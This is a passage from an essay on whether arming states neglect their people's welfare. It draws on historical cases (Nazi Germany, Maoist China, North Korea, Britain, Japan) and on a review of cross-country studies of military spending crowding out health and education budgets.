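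Two studies of what people bought support the claim that Germans ate worse, but not the claim that they were malnourished. Spoerer and Streb (2010), in *Guns and Butter*, found that the diet of 1935–36 was inferior to that of 1927–28, although output per head was much higher. *Feast or famine*, an analysis of 4,376 household budgets from 1927 and 1937, estimated that price controls cost an average working-class family 7% of its disposable income. Families ate pork, potatoes and rye bread instead of the beef, fruit and wheat they wanted, though these foods were not necessarily less nourishing. Some of the child deaths had nothing to do with food. Diphtheria killed more children than any other cause, and German officials relied on isolation and disinfection when other countries were already vaccinating.

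The shortages seem not to have hurt the regime politically. Mass unemployment had ended, and more members of each family had wages, which probably won the regime more loyalty than expensive beef lost it. But hunger had helped to bring on the revolution of 1918, and Hitler feared that food shortages would cause unrest in the industrial cities, which is why the state controlled prices. Germany in these years had a mild decoupling of state power from citizens' welfare, which lasted about five years. Nobody can know whether it would have lasted twenty, because the regime started a war and lost it.

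### China, 1958–64

China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Guidelines from July 1958, quoted in The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, ordered that other construction projects "take second place" to the bomb. The Soviet Union had promised to supply a model bomb but never sent it. The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960, while China was in the middle of a famine, according to Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction*. The Chinese government carried on alone and exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

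The CIA's *Cost of the Program*, a paper from about 1965, put China's military and related spending at around 10% of output, a higher share than in Britain or France. Estimates of the cost of the bomb itself ranged from $250 million to nearly $7 billion. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (1966), Barnett, an American army officer, added up the costs of each mine, reactor and laboratory and estimated a total of $2.5 billion from 1957 to 1964. That is about 0.7% of China's output in those years, based on the output figures he cites.

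China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) finds that after the state had taken its share of the harvest, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass death. People starved because the food was unevenly distributed between places. In the famine years, and in no others, death rates were highest in the regions that grew the most food per person.

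They attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and didn't lower it when the harvest failed. They also demanded a larger share from fertile regions. Suppose a fertile region expects to grow 300 kg of grain per person and a poor one 220 kg, and the state plans to leave each with 200 kg. The fertile region then owes 100 kg and the poor one 20 kg. If both harvests come in 30% short, the fertile region grows 210 kg and keeps 110 kg, so its people have less to eat than those in the poor region, which grows 154 kg and keeps 134 kg.

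Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. Because official harvest reports from those years were inflated, they estimated harvests from weather and soil. They also checked their results against the number of people born around the famine who were still alive in 1990. Other research attributes about 16% of the deaths to the political radicalism of local leaders, which leaves a good deal unexplained.

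This was a failure of state capacity as well as a cruel policy. The government could make villages hand over grain, but poor communications and political fear kept it from learning in time how much they had grown and from changing its orders. Survivors born during the famine were about 3 cm shorter as adults than they would otherwise have been, according to research that Brainerd cites.

The CIA paper judged that China's advanced weapons programme had been well protected during the worst of the food crisis, from late 1960 to early 1962. It thought the programme's greater burden was its use of scientists, since China had very few senior ones and a large share of the best worked on weapons. That left too few to build up the fertiliser industry or teach the next generation, and two of the country's largest steel mills were still crippled five years after the Soviet engineers left. Zhou Enlai,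 the prime minister, told visitors in November 1964 that the bomb had been an enormous burden on the economy.

Beijing eased the famine from 1961 by taking less grain from farmers, buying wheat from Canada and Australia, and letting families farm small plots again. Survival rates recovered quickly and kept improving through the years when China tested its hydrogen bomb. Mao lost some influence over economic policy for a few years, but the party never came close to losing power. China therefore meets the third condition. It meets the first only partly, because its nuclear capability advanced while its economy shrank, and the second for a few catastrophic years.

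### North Korea

North Korea keeps about 1.2 million people in uniform out of a population of some 26 million. It tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017 and first launched an intercontinental missile in 2017. The US State Department's estimates for the 2010s put military spending at roughly a fifth to a quarter of output, the highest share in the world, though the size of the economy is itself an outside guess. The government reports spending about 16% of its state budget on the military, which is a different measure and impossible to check.

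North Korea's famine came in the mid-1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and its cheap oil and fertiliser stopped arriving. Floods in 1995 and 1996 ruined harvests that were already failing, and the state ration system broke down, first in the industrial north-east. Meng and colleagues cite the common estimate of 2 to 3 million deaths, about a tenth of the population, but warn that reliable accounts are scarce. Demographers who compared the 1993 and 2008 censuses arrived at far lower figures, mostly between 250,000 and 1 million.

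North and South Koreans share their ancestry, so differences in height between them reflect how they have lived. Before Korea was divided, northerners were if anything slightly taller. Daniel Schwekendiek, who studies Korean living standards, compared a 2002 United Nations survey with South Korean data and found that northern pre-school children were up to 13 cm shorter. This has affected the North's army, which has lowered its minimum height for recruits, according to outlets run by defectors.

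However, North Korean children's nutrition improved later, in the same years that the nuclear programme advanced most. Surveys with United Nations support found that 62% of young children were too short for their age in 1998 and 19% in 2017. The first survey missed some counties, so the real fall may be somewhat smaller. Foreign food aid helped, as did the private markets that grew up when rations stopped. The state sometimes tolerated these markets and sometimes harassed them, but they let families feed themselves, so the government no longer had to feed everyone. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization still estimated in 2024 that over 45% of the population was undernourished, though it had to model the figure without access to the country.

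Russia has since become a major source of income. North Korea has sold it millions of artillery shells and, from October 2024, sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for it. South Korean intelligence estimated in September 2025 that about 2,000 of them had died. Outside estimates of North Korea's earnings from Russia range from about $1 billion to more than $10 billion, because outsiders don't know what Russia pays for a shell or how much it pays in oil, food and military technology. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.7% in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years, and attributed part of the growth to trade with Russia. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, probably around $2 billion worth in 2025.

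Some of this new money may be reaching ordinary people. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un called the failure to supply the provinces with basic goods a serious political issue, and promised to build modern factories for food, clothing and household products in twenty counties a year for ten years. Soldiers do much of the building. He later added hospitals to the plan. A large general hospital opened in Pyongyang in October 2025, more than five years after construction began. The first of the county hospitals followed that autumn, and twenty a year are planned from 2026. State television has documented the openings well, but its coverage is a poor guide to whether the factories have raw materials or the hospitals have medicine. International aid workers might have measured the results, but they left during the pandemic and the government had not let them return by late 2025.

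The test gives different results for North Korea in different periods. In the 1990s people starved, but state power was shrinking too, as factories closed and the army ran short of fuel. From about 2006 the state grew much more powerful while children's nutrition improved from a very poor level. The state has still done far less for its people than its resources allow, because it spends perhaps a fifth of the country's output on the military. The third condition is the clearest, as the Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine that might have brought down many governments. But Kim's factory-building programme suggests that he doesn't assume the provinces will stay compliant.

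### Who the rulers protected

Each of these governments protected the people whose work was hardest to replace or whose anger would have been most dangerous. Stalin's government gave city residents food rations while villagers starved. Mao's fed urban workers with grain from the countryside, built comfortable houses for senior scientists and excused them from much of the political activity that disrupted other people's work. North Korea gave Pyongyang and the army priority over the north-east.

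Peasants were poorly protected even though the state needed their grain, because it could take the grain by force and they were scattered and watched. This weakens the theory that being needed keeps people safe, since a ruler who needs the harvest can still take too much of it in a bad year. In Germany, by contrast, the big cities did worst even though the regime feared their workers, and the harm came from policies meant partly to keep those workers content.

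### How much of the harm came from the weapons

The four governments neglected their people for different reasons, and weapons were not always the main one. The link is most direct in Germany, where rearmament used up the foreign currency that would have bought meat and dairy products. Less arming would have meant more food within months. Price controls and a late start on vaccination added to the damage, but these were more the result of bad policy than of rearmament.

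Arms played a smaller part in the famines in the Soviet Union in 1932 and China in 1959. The Soviet army still took a small share of output when the famine struck, and collectivisation caused the famine. Stalin did want heavy industry partly for its military value, so his military and industrial motives can't be fully separated. China's bomb cost less than 1% of output, and grain exports, which paid for industrial equipment and expertise, took about 2% of the harvest. Giving up the bomb or the exports would not have corrected a quota system that took grain from the wrong villages. The bomb did its harm more slowly, by using money that could have built fertiliser plants. Barnett calculated that $2.4 billion, almost exactly what he thought the bomb had cost, would have bought enough plants to meet the lowest estimate of the country's needs.

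The loss of Soviet support and the failure of collective farming were probably the largest causes of North Korea's famine. Sanctions were not a main cause, since the United Nations didn't impose its broad trade bans until 2016 and 2017, though those bans have hurt people since. But the government could have ended the hunger much sooner. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, who wrote a history of the famine, estimated that $100 to $200 million of imports, equal to 1 or 2% of national income, would have closed the food gap in most years. In 1999, when foreign aid was arriving, the government cut its own grain purchases and bought about forty fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan.

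## Historical cases in which the need for soldiers improved welfare

Some governments have responded to military danger by feeding, treating and schooling the people they expected to need as soldiers, though Stalin, Hitler, Mao and the Kims all armed at their people's expense. In 1828 a Prussian general, Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn, complained to his king that the Rhineland produced too few recruits because its children worked in textile mills. In 1839 Prussia banned factory work for children under nine and limited the hours of older children. Horn's complaint can't have been the only reason for the law, because the education minister had begun looking into child factory labor in 1824.

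The need for soldiers gives a government a reason to improve welfare only if the army needs most of the men who are fit to serve. Suppose 300,000 men turn twenty each year and half of them are fit. If the government wants 60,000 recruits, it can choose among 150,000 fit men. If it wants 180,000, it is 30,000 short. It can then accept weaker men, as North Korea did when it lowered its minimum height, or spend money on children and wait fifteen years for better recruits. Spending on children appeals only to governments that plan that far ahead.

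Illiteracy was a military problem too. When the American army tested 1.7 million men in 1918, about 30% could not read the forms properly.

### Britain after the Boer War

Britain had no conscription when it went to war with the Boer republics in southern Africa in 1899, but it eventually sent almost 450,000 men from Britain and its colonies. Army doctors in York, Leeds and Sheffield rejected nearly half of the men they examined between 1897 and 1901. In 1902 Major-General Frederick Maurice claimed that of every five men who wanted to enlist, only two were effective soldiers two years later.

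The government appointed a committee on "physical deterioration", which reported in 1904. Its members found no proof that the population was getting weaker from one generation to the next. They thought the recruiting figures were a poor guide, because the army attracted mainly men who could not find other work. But they described much hunger, overcrowding and untreated illness among poor children, and recommended school medical inspections and meals for the underfed. In 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide meals, and from 1907 it required them to inspect pupils' health. It left treatment optional, and by 1912 fewer than half of the authorities in England and Wales were providing meals.

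The army's troubles made child hunger a matter of national defence, which helped persuade people who disliked spending public money on the poor. Parliament also faced other pressures. The meals law began as a bill by a Labour member, William Wilson, shortly after his party won 29 seats in the 1906 election. Compulsory schooling also meant that teachers saw hungry children every morning.

Conscription in the First World War exposed the same problem on a larger scale. Medical boards examined 2.4 million men in the war's last year and graded only about 36% as fully fit. Officials estimated that neglect of public health had deprived the army of more than a million men. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, used the army's medical grades to warn that "you cannot maintain an A-1 empire with a C-3 population", and promised better housing and health services. The government created a Ministry of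 Health in 1919.

Infant deaths in England and Wales fell from about 150 per 1,000 births around 1900 to under 100 in 1918. Families were getting smaller and towns cleaner, so worries about military strength explain at most part of that fall. The historian Jay Winter argued that the war itself improved the health of poor civilians, because full employment and food controls gave them more to eat. Linda Bryder, another historian, objected that deaths from tuberculosis rose during the war.

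### Japan in 1938

Japan in the 1930s is a better test than Britain of whether an army's needs can improve welfare where citizens have little say, because the military increasingly dominated Japan's government, while British voters could push for school meals themselves.

In 1935 about 40% of young Japanese men failed the army's medical examination. Chikahiko Koizumi, who headed the army's medical bureau, campaigned for a ministry to improve the nation's health. According to JACAR, a Japanese government archive, the Ministry of Health and Welfare opened on 11 January 1938, six months after full-scale war with China began, and the National Health Insurance Act took effect that July. Koizumi became health minister in 1941 and pressed villages to set up insurance societies. By the end of the war the societies covered about 40 million people, more than half the population.

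*War and Welfare Policy in Japan* (Kasza, 2002) ranks 1937 to 1945 as the most innovative period in the history of Japanese public welfare, comparable to the 1880s in Germany. *War and Authoritarianism in the Formation of the Japanese Welfare State* similarly argues that although relief work changed a good deal after the rice riots of 1918, Japan acquired its significant social insurance institutions only under authoritarian rule and total war.

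The army's demands probably sped up and enlarged an insurance reform that civilian officials already wanted. Japan Health Policy NOW's *The history of public healthcare insurance* traces the law to older schemes in which farming villages pooled money for medical care, and to the example of Sweden and Denmark. The government put the bill to parliament in 1937, before the ministry existed, but it lapsed when the lower house was dissolved. Insurance for employees was older still. After a shaky start, it grew as the military needed more labour, and in 1934 the government extended it to firms with as few as five workers, according to Japan Health Policy NOW's *Historical Overview*.

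Insurance did not make wartime Japan healthy either. The army drafted doctors, medicines ran short, and schoolchildren were shorter in 1948 than in 1939. Ordinary people gained most from the insurance system after the war, when Japan no longer had a conscript army and a democratic government expanded the system to cover the whole population by 1961.

### When armies needed millions

Britain and Japan could be exceptions, so it helps to look at many countries at once. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are their averages for years at war:

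| Century | Average army | Share of population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They attribute the jump mainly to railways. Earlier armies lived largely off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that wartime armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, when France first made heavy use of railways in a war. In most of their estimates, each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with roughly 35,000 to 44,000 more soldiers.

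Countries that wanted armies might have built more railways for that reason. The three researchers think this is unlikely to have inflated their estimate of the railways' effect on army size, because governments that took over railways for military reasons tended to build less new track afterwards. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, which did not need trains to reach the fighting. Between 1813 and 1917, the number of soldiers rose by 1,231% and the number of sailors by a little over 150%.

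The spread of railways was also associated with universal conscription, a draft that the rich could not buy their way out of, but not with older, more selective drafts. Universal conscription matters for welfare because it gave influential families a stake in how the army treated its soldiers, whereas selective drafts took mainly poor men.

Onorato and colleagues' measurements of armies show that a great power might have needed most of its fit young men in roughly the century after 1859. They did not measure how people lived.

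### Schools and social spending

*Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2014) found that primary enrolment was higher in countries with a military rival or a recent foreign war, after controlling for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. The study covers European countries since the nineteenth century and a larger group of countries since 1945.

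A government that is already building a stronger state might both open schools and start conflicts. To address this, the researchers looked at rivalries between a country's neighbours and third countries, which the country itself presumably did not start. These rivalries also predicted enrolment, and using them increased the estimated effect of rivalry. However, neighbours' rivalries can also disrupt trade or spread political ideas, so the method doesn't completely isolate the effect of fear of war. The 2014 draft suggested that rivalry caused enrolment to rise. The published version, *Education and military rivalry* (2019), describes the results more cautiously as associations.

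French school reform shows why the argument is appealing but hard to prove. In 1863, about a fifth of French people spoke no standard French. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, French journalists wrote that the Prussian schoolteacher had won the war, and in the 1880s the education minister Jules Ferry made primary school free and compulsory. The state built 17,320 schools, which taught pupils that their first duty was to defend the fatherland. But the defeat had also toppled the emperor and brought in a republic, so fear of military weakness and wider political rights arrived together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Literacy had also nominally reached 80% by 1870, before Ferry's reforms.

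Japan was not a democracy when it expanded schooling after 1868, so the expansion is easier to attribute to military need. Its new leaders had seen American warships force the country to open to trade, and they believed that mass schooling was a source of Western military power. In 1872 they ordered four years of compulsory school. Angry taxpayers destroyed at least 2,000 schools, mostly by fire, but enrolment rose from 28% of school-age children in 1873 to 98% in 1910.

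Aghion and colleagues also found that democracies increased investment in education more than autocracies did when threatened, although without a threat, democracy was associated with less investment. If they are right, the need for soldiers has on average protected people less in autocracies, where they have the fewest other protections.

Welfare spending also rose after big wars. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, describe a study of eighteen Western countries that scored how hard the Second World War had hit each one, using measures such as its length, its casualties and whether fighting took place at home. The harder-hit countries spent a larger share of GDP on social programmes until the late 1960s. The difference then lost statistical significance and had practically vanished by 1980. The estimates control for income,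 the number of old people, trade, left-wing parties in government and the age of the welfare state, which are many variables for a sample of eighteen countries.

Some of this money only compensated people for the harm of war. In 1950, pensions and other help for war victims made up more than 30% of social spending in some countries and none of it in others. A pension helps a war widow, but it doesn't make her better off than if her husband had lived. The taxes that paid for the wars benefited the poor more generally. Conscripts' families resented employers who stayed at home and profited, and governments responded by taxing the rich much more heavily. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% to 77% during the First World War.

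### Votes, unions and obedient children

People who fought in mass armies often gained votes and stronger unions at about the same time, and these brought further welfare gains. In 1916 Germany obliged men aged 17 to 60 to work in the arms industry. In return, the government gave labour representatives seats on arbitration boards and let workers in large firms elect committees. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had concluded that he could not win the war if the working class opposed him. The workers' leverage came more from the state's need for their labour than from its need for soldiers, because they made shells and could strike.

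Sweden, though neutral, introduced wartime allowances for soldiers' families and later turned them into a general family benefit. Its Social Democratic governments and growing economy would probably have produced a large welfare state anyway. But the effects of war and voting are hard to separate, because several countries extended the vote after 1918 partly in recognition of what soldiers and women workers had done.

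Many states raised mass armies but did little for the people who served in them. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, but its 1897 census found that only about a fifth of the population could read. Hitler brought back conscription in 1935, at a time when the average height of German children was not increasing. Obinger and colleagues doubt that their findings apply to colonial wars, civil wars or less intense fighting. During the world wars, social spending stagnated or fell in many countries, so the gains came mostly in the years of preparation or after the peace, if the state survived to pay for them.

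Governments also expanded schooling for reasons unrelated to foreign enemies. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan assembled enrolment figures for 42 countries in Europe and the Americas from 1828 onwards, which Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025) describes as the broadest record of its kind. She found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars. Chile's government did so in the provinces that had rebelled in 1859. According to Paglayan in UC San Diego's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, politicians hoped that sitting still, keeping to a timetable and marching silently to break would teach poor children to obey.

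Children taught to obey could still learn to read, so schooling improved their welfare whatever its motive. But if Paglayan is right, some governments built schools because they needed obedient citizens, and they would still have that reason if they needed fewer soldiers. Both explanations can apply to the same schools, as in France and Japan, where leaders wanted children who would obey the state and also fight for it.

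### What happens when armies shrink

The period of mass armies seems to have ended in the late twentieth century. Onorato and colleagues found that the share of the population in uniform during wars was about two percentage points lower after 1970, around the time that accurate cruise missiles became practical. This evidence is weaker than their finding on railways, because great powers have fought few large wars since 1970 and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the researchers leave out both world wars.

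Western welfare states did not shrink when their armies did. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and most of Western Europe did the same after the Cold War, yet rich democracies now spend a larger share of their output on social programmes than they did in 1980. Even if the need for soldiers helped create these services, other pressures now sustain them. Pensioners vote, and the millions of people who use hospitals and schools would turn against a government that closed them.

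An autocracy has fewer of those other reasons, so a smaller need for soldiers could do the most harm there. Even the need for a large army may not improve welfare if the state can pay men to enlist, as Russia now does, because poor men accept the money more readily. If drones and automated forces cut the number of recruits needed in the earlier example from 180,000 to 60,000, the unfitness of half the country's young men would no longer be a military problem. The government would still want healthy, well-trained technicians, but it could get them from a few good schools.

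## Cross-country statistics on military spending, health and education

Germany's government neglected its people while it armed in the 1930s, whereas Japan's government expanded health insurance in 1938, partly because the army needed fit recruits. Individual cases like these can't show which pattern is more common, so economists and political scientists compare the budgets of many countries over many years to see whether spending on health and education falls when military spending rises.

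The results have been inconsistent from the start. In 1969 the political scientist Bruce Russett found that defence spending had grown at the expense of civilian spending in the United States, Britain and France, but not in Canada. When he re-examined the American figures in 1982, he found no trade-off. A 1983 study of 18 Latin American countries found a trade-off only in El Salvador. In ten of the others, military and education spending tended to rise together. *Guns and butter?* (Coutts, Daoud and colleagues, 2019) reviews this early work and concludes that fifty years of research have produced no consensus.

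### A falling share is not always a cut

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose a government has a budget of 100 and spends 10 on the military and 10 on health. It then borrows 5 and spends it on the military. The budget is now 105, so health's share has fallen from 10% to 9.5%, although health spending has not changed. If the government also spent another 0.4 on health, the share would still be only 9.9%. Shares of a budget must add up to 100%, so when the military's share rises, other shares tend to fall, even if spending on them does not.

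Shares of GDP can mislead in the opposite direction. If a war shrinks the economy from 1,000 to 800 and health spending falls 12%, from 50 to 44, health's share of GDP rises from 5% to 5.5%.

Spending per person, adjusted for prices, avoids both problems but can still hide crowding out. Suppose health spending would have grown by 3% a year, but the government freezes it to pay for arms. Health spending doesn't fall, but after five years it is 14% lower than it would have been. According to *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025), Britain did something like this in the mid-1930s, when it halted the growth of spending on education and social affairs while it slowly rearmed. Crowding out is the gap between actual spending and what would have been spent otherwise. Budgets don't record the second figure, so researchers have to estimate it.

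### Studies that find crowding out

Fan, Liu and Coyte (2018), in *Do military expenditures crowd-out health expenditures?*, studied 197 countries from 2000 to 2013. They assumed that governments decide on health, military and other spending together, so they estimated an equation for each and allowed the error terms to be correlated. Where military spending was a larger share of GDP, health spending was a smaller one, whether they counted only public health spending or private spending too. Recessions tend to raise both shares, which would hide a trade-off, so this result is harder to dismiss. But the study links spending in the same year, and a crisis could raise military spending and shrink the health budget at the same time.

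*Does military expenditure crowd out health-care spending?* (Ikegami and Wang, 2022) covers 116 countries from 2000 to 2017. Health budgets change slowly, so its equations include the previous year's health spending as well as income, the numbers of old and young people, and the share of health care that is publicly funded. To reduce the risk of mistaking effects for causes, it uses the system generalised method of moments, in which earlier values of each variable stand in for current ones, because a crisis this year can't have caused last year's budget.

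Ikegami and Wang found that when military spending rose, total health spending per person rose too, but the government's own health spending took a smaller share of its budget. Both can happen if budgets are growing or if families are paying more themselves. Ikegami and Wang point out that a falling share need not mean falling spending, but they prefer shares because governments can raise only so much money. They read the fall as evidence that armies compete successfully for that money.

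They also tested whether the effect depends on income. In their equation, the percentage change in health's budget share for each 1% rise in the military's share is a + b × ln(income per person). With invented values of −0.6 for a and 0.06 for b, a 10% rise in the military's share would lower health's share by 1.9% in a country with an income of $1,000 per person, by 0.9% at $5,000, and hardly at all at $22,000. The real estimates also show crowding out concentrated in low- and middle-income countries.

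Ikegami and Wang hold the publicly funded part of health care constant in their model, which probably hides some of the damage. If a government cuts clinics to buy arms and patients pay more as a result, that part shrinks, so holding it constant removes some of the change they are looking for. They also had to leave out countries whose data were missing because of war or the collapse of a regime, and cuts may well have been worst there.

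### Thirty-three African countries and three methods

In *Military Spending and Crowding-Out Effects*, David, Miningou and colleagues (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applied three methods to the same data on 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2023 and got different answers. Over that time, the military's share of government spending in the region fell from 12% to about 7%, but in Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali and Niger, where armed groups have spread, it rose from 8% in 2014 to about 13%.

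The simplest method was to identify surges, defined as years when military spending was in the top 30% both for that country and for the whole sample. Health's share of the budget fell by up to 0.3 percentage points two to four years after a surge, but education's share did not fall significantly.

The team also predicted each country's military spending from the state of its economy, its debt, its export prices, the aid it received and the number of people killed in conflict, and treated the difference between actual and predicted spending as a surprise. A typical upward surprise lowered health's share by less than half a percentage point after a year and had almost no effect on education. But a surprise may have causes that also affect health spending. If a general takes over the presidency and puts the army ahead of health care, military spending will rise unexpectedly and health spending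 may fall, even if a loan paid for the military increase.

The researchers' preferred method, instrumental variables, tries to solve this problem. It requires an "instrument", something that changes military spending and can affect health spending only by doing so. Suppose the world price of ammunition jumps, and a government that imports a lot of it has to spend 10 million more on its army than a similar government that imports none. If the importing government's health budget then falls 3 million behind the other's, the estimated effect is:

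change in health spending ÷ change in military spending = −3 ÷ 10 = −0.3

Each extra million spent on the army has reduced health spending by 300,000. The president's preferences don't bias this estimate, because the president didn't set the price of ammunition.

The estimate can be wrong if the instrument affects health by another route. If imported medicine becomes more expensive at the same time as ammunition, the calculation wrongly attributes the resulting shortages to military spending. The estimate is also unreliable if the instrument hardly changes military spending, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors produce huge estimates.

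David and colleagues used three instruments together: the value of a country's weapons imports, its share of all military spending in the region, and the American price of ammunition multiplied by the value of the arms it buys from the United States. They estimated that after a typical rise in the military's budget share (one standard deviation, or about 1.35 percentage points), health's share was about 0.8 points lower after one year and nearly 1.3 points lower after five. Education's share did not change at first but was an estimated 1.1 points lower after five years. Most education money pays teachers, whom governments can't easily dismiss, whereas a health ministry can put off buying medicines or repairing equipment.

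Borrowing alone can't explain falls this large. Health receives about 7% of government spending in the region and education just under 18%. If a government raised the military's share by 1.35 points through borrowing and cut nothing, health's share would fall by about 0.1 points and education's by less than 0.3.

The estimates may be too large, however. Health and education together lose 2.4 points, far more than the military gains at the start. That could happen if military spending kept rising for several years, or if interest payments also grew. The instruments could also be poor. A government chooses how many weapons to import and how much to spend on its army, so a president who moves money from clinics to the army changes two of the three instruments directly. Only the ammunition price comes from outside the government, and even that is multiplied by what the government chooses to buy.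 The results don't hold up when the team drops any one instrument, or when it allows the instruments a small direct effect on education spending.

The team also found no significant fall in health spending per person or education spending per school-age child. So there is better evidence that African governments give health and education a lower priority when they arm than that clinics and schools end up with less money. If the economy is growing, though, flat spending per person can mean that people are getting less than their country can afford. Health spending did fall by about half a percentage point of GDP after five years.

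Military spending crowded out health spending where foreign aid was scarce, but not where it was plentiful. Where donors gave large health grants, health's share of the budget even rose. The results for education did not depend on aid. Countries with good and bad governance did not differ significantly. This suggests that aid may protect health spending better than good governance does, in which case recent aid cuts would be more dangerous in countries that are increasing military spending.

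### Studies that find few cuts

In *Guns and Butter: The Fiscal Consequences of Rearmament and War*, Marzian and Trebesch (2026) collected detailed central government budgets for 20 countries from 1870 to 2022 and identified 114 military spending booms. They found little evidence that governments cut social spending to pay for them. Governments borrowed, especially in wartime, and raised taxes, which then stayed higher for 15 years or more. Their earlier work on 113 build-ups found that the typical build-up lasted five years and added about 1.5% of GDP to military spending, while non-military spending also grew on average. Social cuts were rare even in the world wars, except in a few countries at the height of the Second World War.

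Their sample consists of the great powers and many European states, which could usually borrow and had tax offices able to collect more revenue. Lin, Ali and Lu (2015) similarly found that military spending rose together with health and education spending in 29 rich countries between 1988 and 2005. They suggested that governments in these countries generally support welfare programmes.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) covers 164 countries since 1946, most of them poorer. It defines a military spending boom as a rise of at least 1% of GDP in the two-year average of military spending, and lists 215 booms, 88% of them in emerging and developing economies. The average boom lasted just over two and a half years and added 2.7% of GDP to military spending. There was no clear sign of crowding out across all the booms.

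Despite that average, social spending fell in a large minority of countries. Governments paid for 39% of the booms mainly by borrowing, 35% mainly by raising more revenue, and 26% mainly by cutting other spending. Where they relied on cuts, non-military spending, excluding interest on debt, fell by more than 20% in real terms within three years, or about 2% of GDP. Some fall was expected, since the IMF grouped the booms by how governments financed them. Social spending accounted for about half of the drop, with losses in health, education and social protection.

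The IMF also found that social spending fell in real terms after wartime booms, while public debt rose by about 14% of GDP. It counts a boom as wartime if there is fighting inside the country around the same time, which was true of almost half the booms. After peacetime booms, social spending did not fall on average, partly because the economy grew faster and brought in more revenue.

Wartime cuts to education spending are poor evidence of a trade-off between military and education budgets, because war also damages the economy. In *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026), three IMF economists report that output falls by about 3% when fighting starts and by about 7% within five years. Tax revenue collapses as well. A government in that position would have less money for schools even if its military budget had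 not changed.

Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *How governments finance and defund military spending*, estimated how governments in 167 countries cover an extra 1% of GDP in military spending. On average they borrow 62% of it, raise 20% through taxes and take 18% from civilian budgets. Governments with low debts take 14% from civilian budgets and those with high debts take 26%. Larger build-ups also bring deeper cuts to civilian budgets.

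If we apply that average to the IMF's typical boom, civilian budgets lose about 0.5% of GDP. A loss of that size, spread across roads, courts, pensions and schools, would be hard to detect in any one of them. This may help explain why some researchers find small cuts and others find none.

The same estimates suggest that a fall in military spending of 1% of GDP raises civilian spending by about 0.5%, while an equal rise lowers it by less than 0.2%.

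#### The Middle East and North Africa

Many of the region's governments are autocratic and several spend very heavily on arms, so we might expect the clearest evidence of neglect here. Coutts and colleagues studied 18 of its countries from 1995 to 2011, when health and military spending each averaged about 5% of GDP. They found no clear link between changes in military spending and changes in health spending within each country. A 10% rise in military spending as a share of GDP was followed by a 0.03% fall in health spending the next year, with a margin of error of about 1% either way. In 2010, the countries that spent most on the military spent least on health, with the Gulf monarchies at the extreme, but the rich Gulf states differ from Lebanon or Tunisia in many ways that may explain this pattern.

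That makes a large immediate effect unlikely, but slower ones are still possible. The main outcome was total health spending, which includes what patients pay, an average of 37% of the total in these countries. If governments cut back and families made up the difference, total spending would not change. The team also ran tests using patients' payments. They tried deaths and injuries from terrorism as an instrument for military spending, but it was a weak one because they found that terrorism had no effect on military spending. Terrorism also puts people in hospital, which can affect health spending directly.

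The researchers add that crowding out may have happened before 1995, during decades of war for which they had no reliable budget data. Two earlier studies of the region, with data starting before 1995, found crowding out. One, on Egypt from 1987 to 2005, found that military spending reduced health spending but was associated with more spending on education. The other, a master's thesis on eight countries from 1990 to 2009, found a large reduction in education spending and a small one in health spending.

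### Why the results disagree

The studies look less contradictory when we set out what each of them measured.

| Study | Sample | Measure of social spending | Result when military spending rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, Liu and Coyte | 197 countries, 2000–2013 | Health, share of GDP | Falls |
| Ikegami and Wang | 116 countries, 2000–2017 | Government health spending, share of budget | Falls, mostly in poorer countries |
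| Ikegami and Wang | Same | Total health spending per person | Rises |
| David and colleagues | 33 African countries, 1990–2023 | Health and education, share of budget | Each falls about 1 point (instrumental variables) |
| David and colleagues | Same | Health per person, education per child | No significant change |
| Coutts and colleagues | 18 Middle Eastern and North African countries, 1995–2011 | Total health spending, share of GDP | No significant change |
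| Marzian and Trebesch | 20 countries, 1870–2022 | Social spending by central government | Little evidence of cuts |
| IMF | 164 countries, since 1946 | Real social spending | No clear fall on average, but falls in wartime |

In the two studies that used both kinds of measure, the losses appeared in budget shares but not in spending per person. This suggests arming usually slows the growth of social spending or lowers its priority. Outright cuts seem less common. They are more likely in countries that are poor, in debt, at war or short of aid, and some of the most repressive autocracies fit that description.

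Hidden military budgets also make the statistics less reliable, and probably make crowding out look rarer than it is. If a government secretly moves money from health to a weapons fund that it leaves out of its accounts, the official figures will show a cut in health and no rise in military spending. A researcher will then conclude that the cut was unrelated to military spending.

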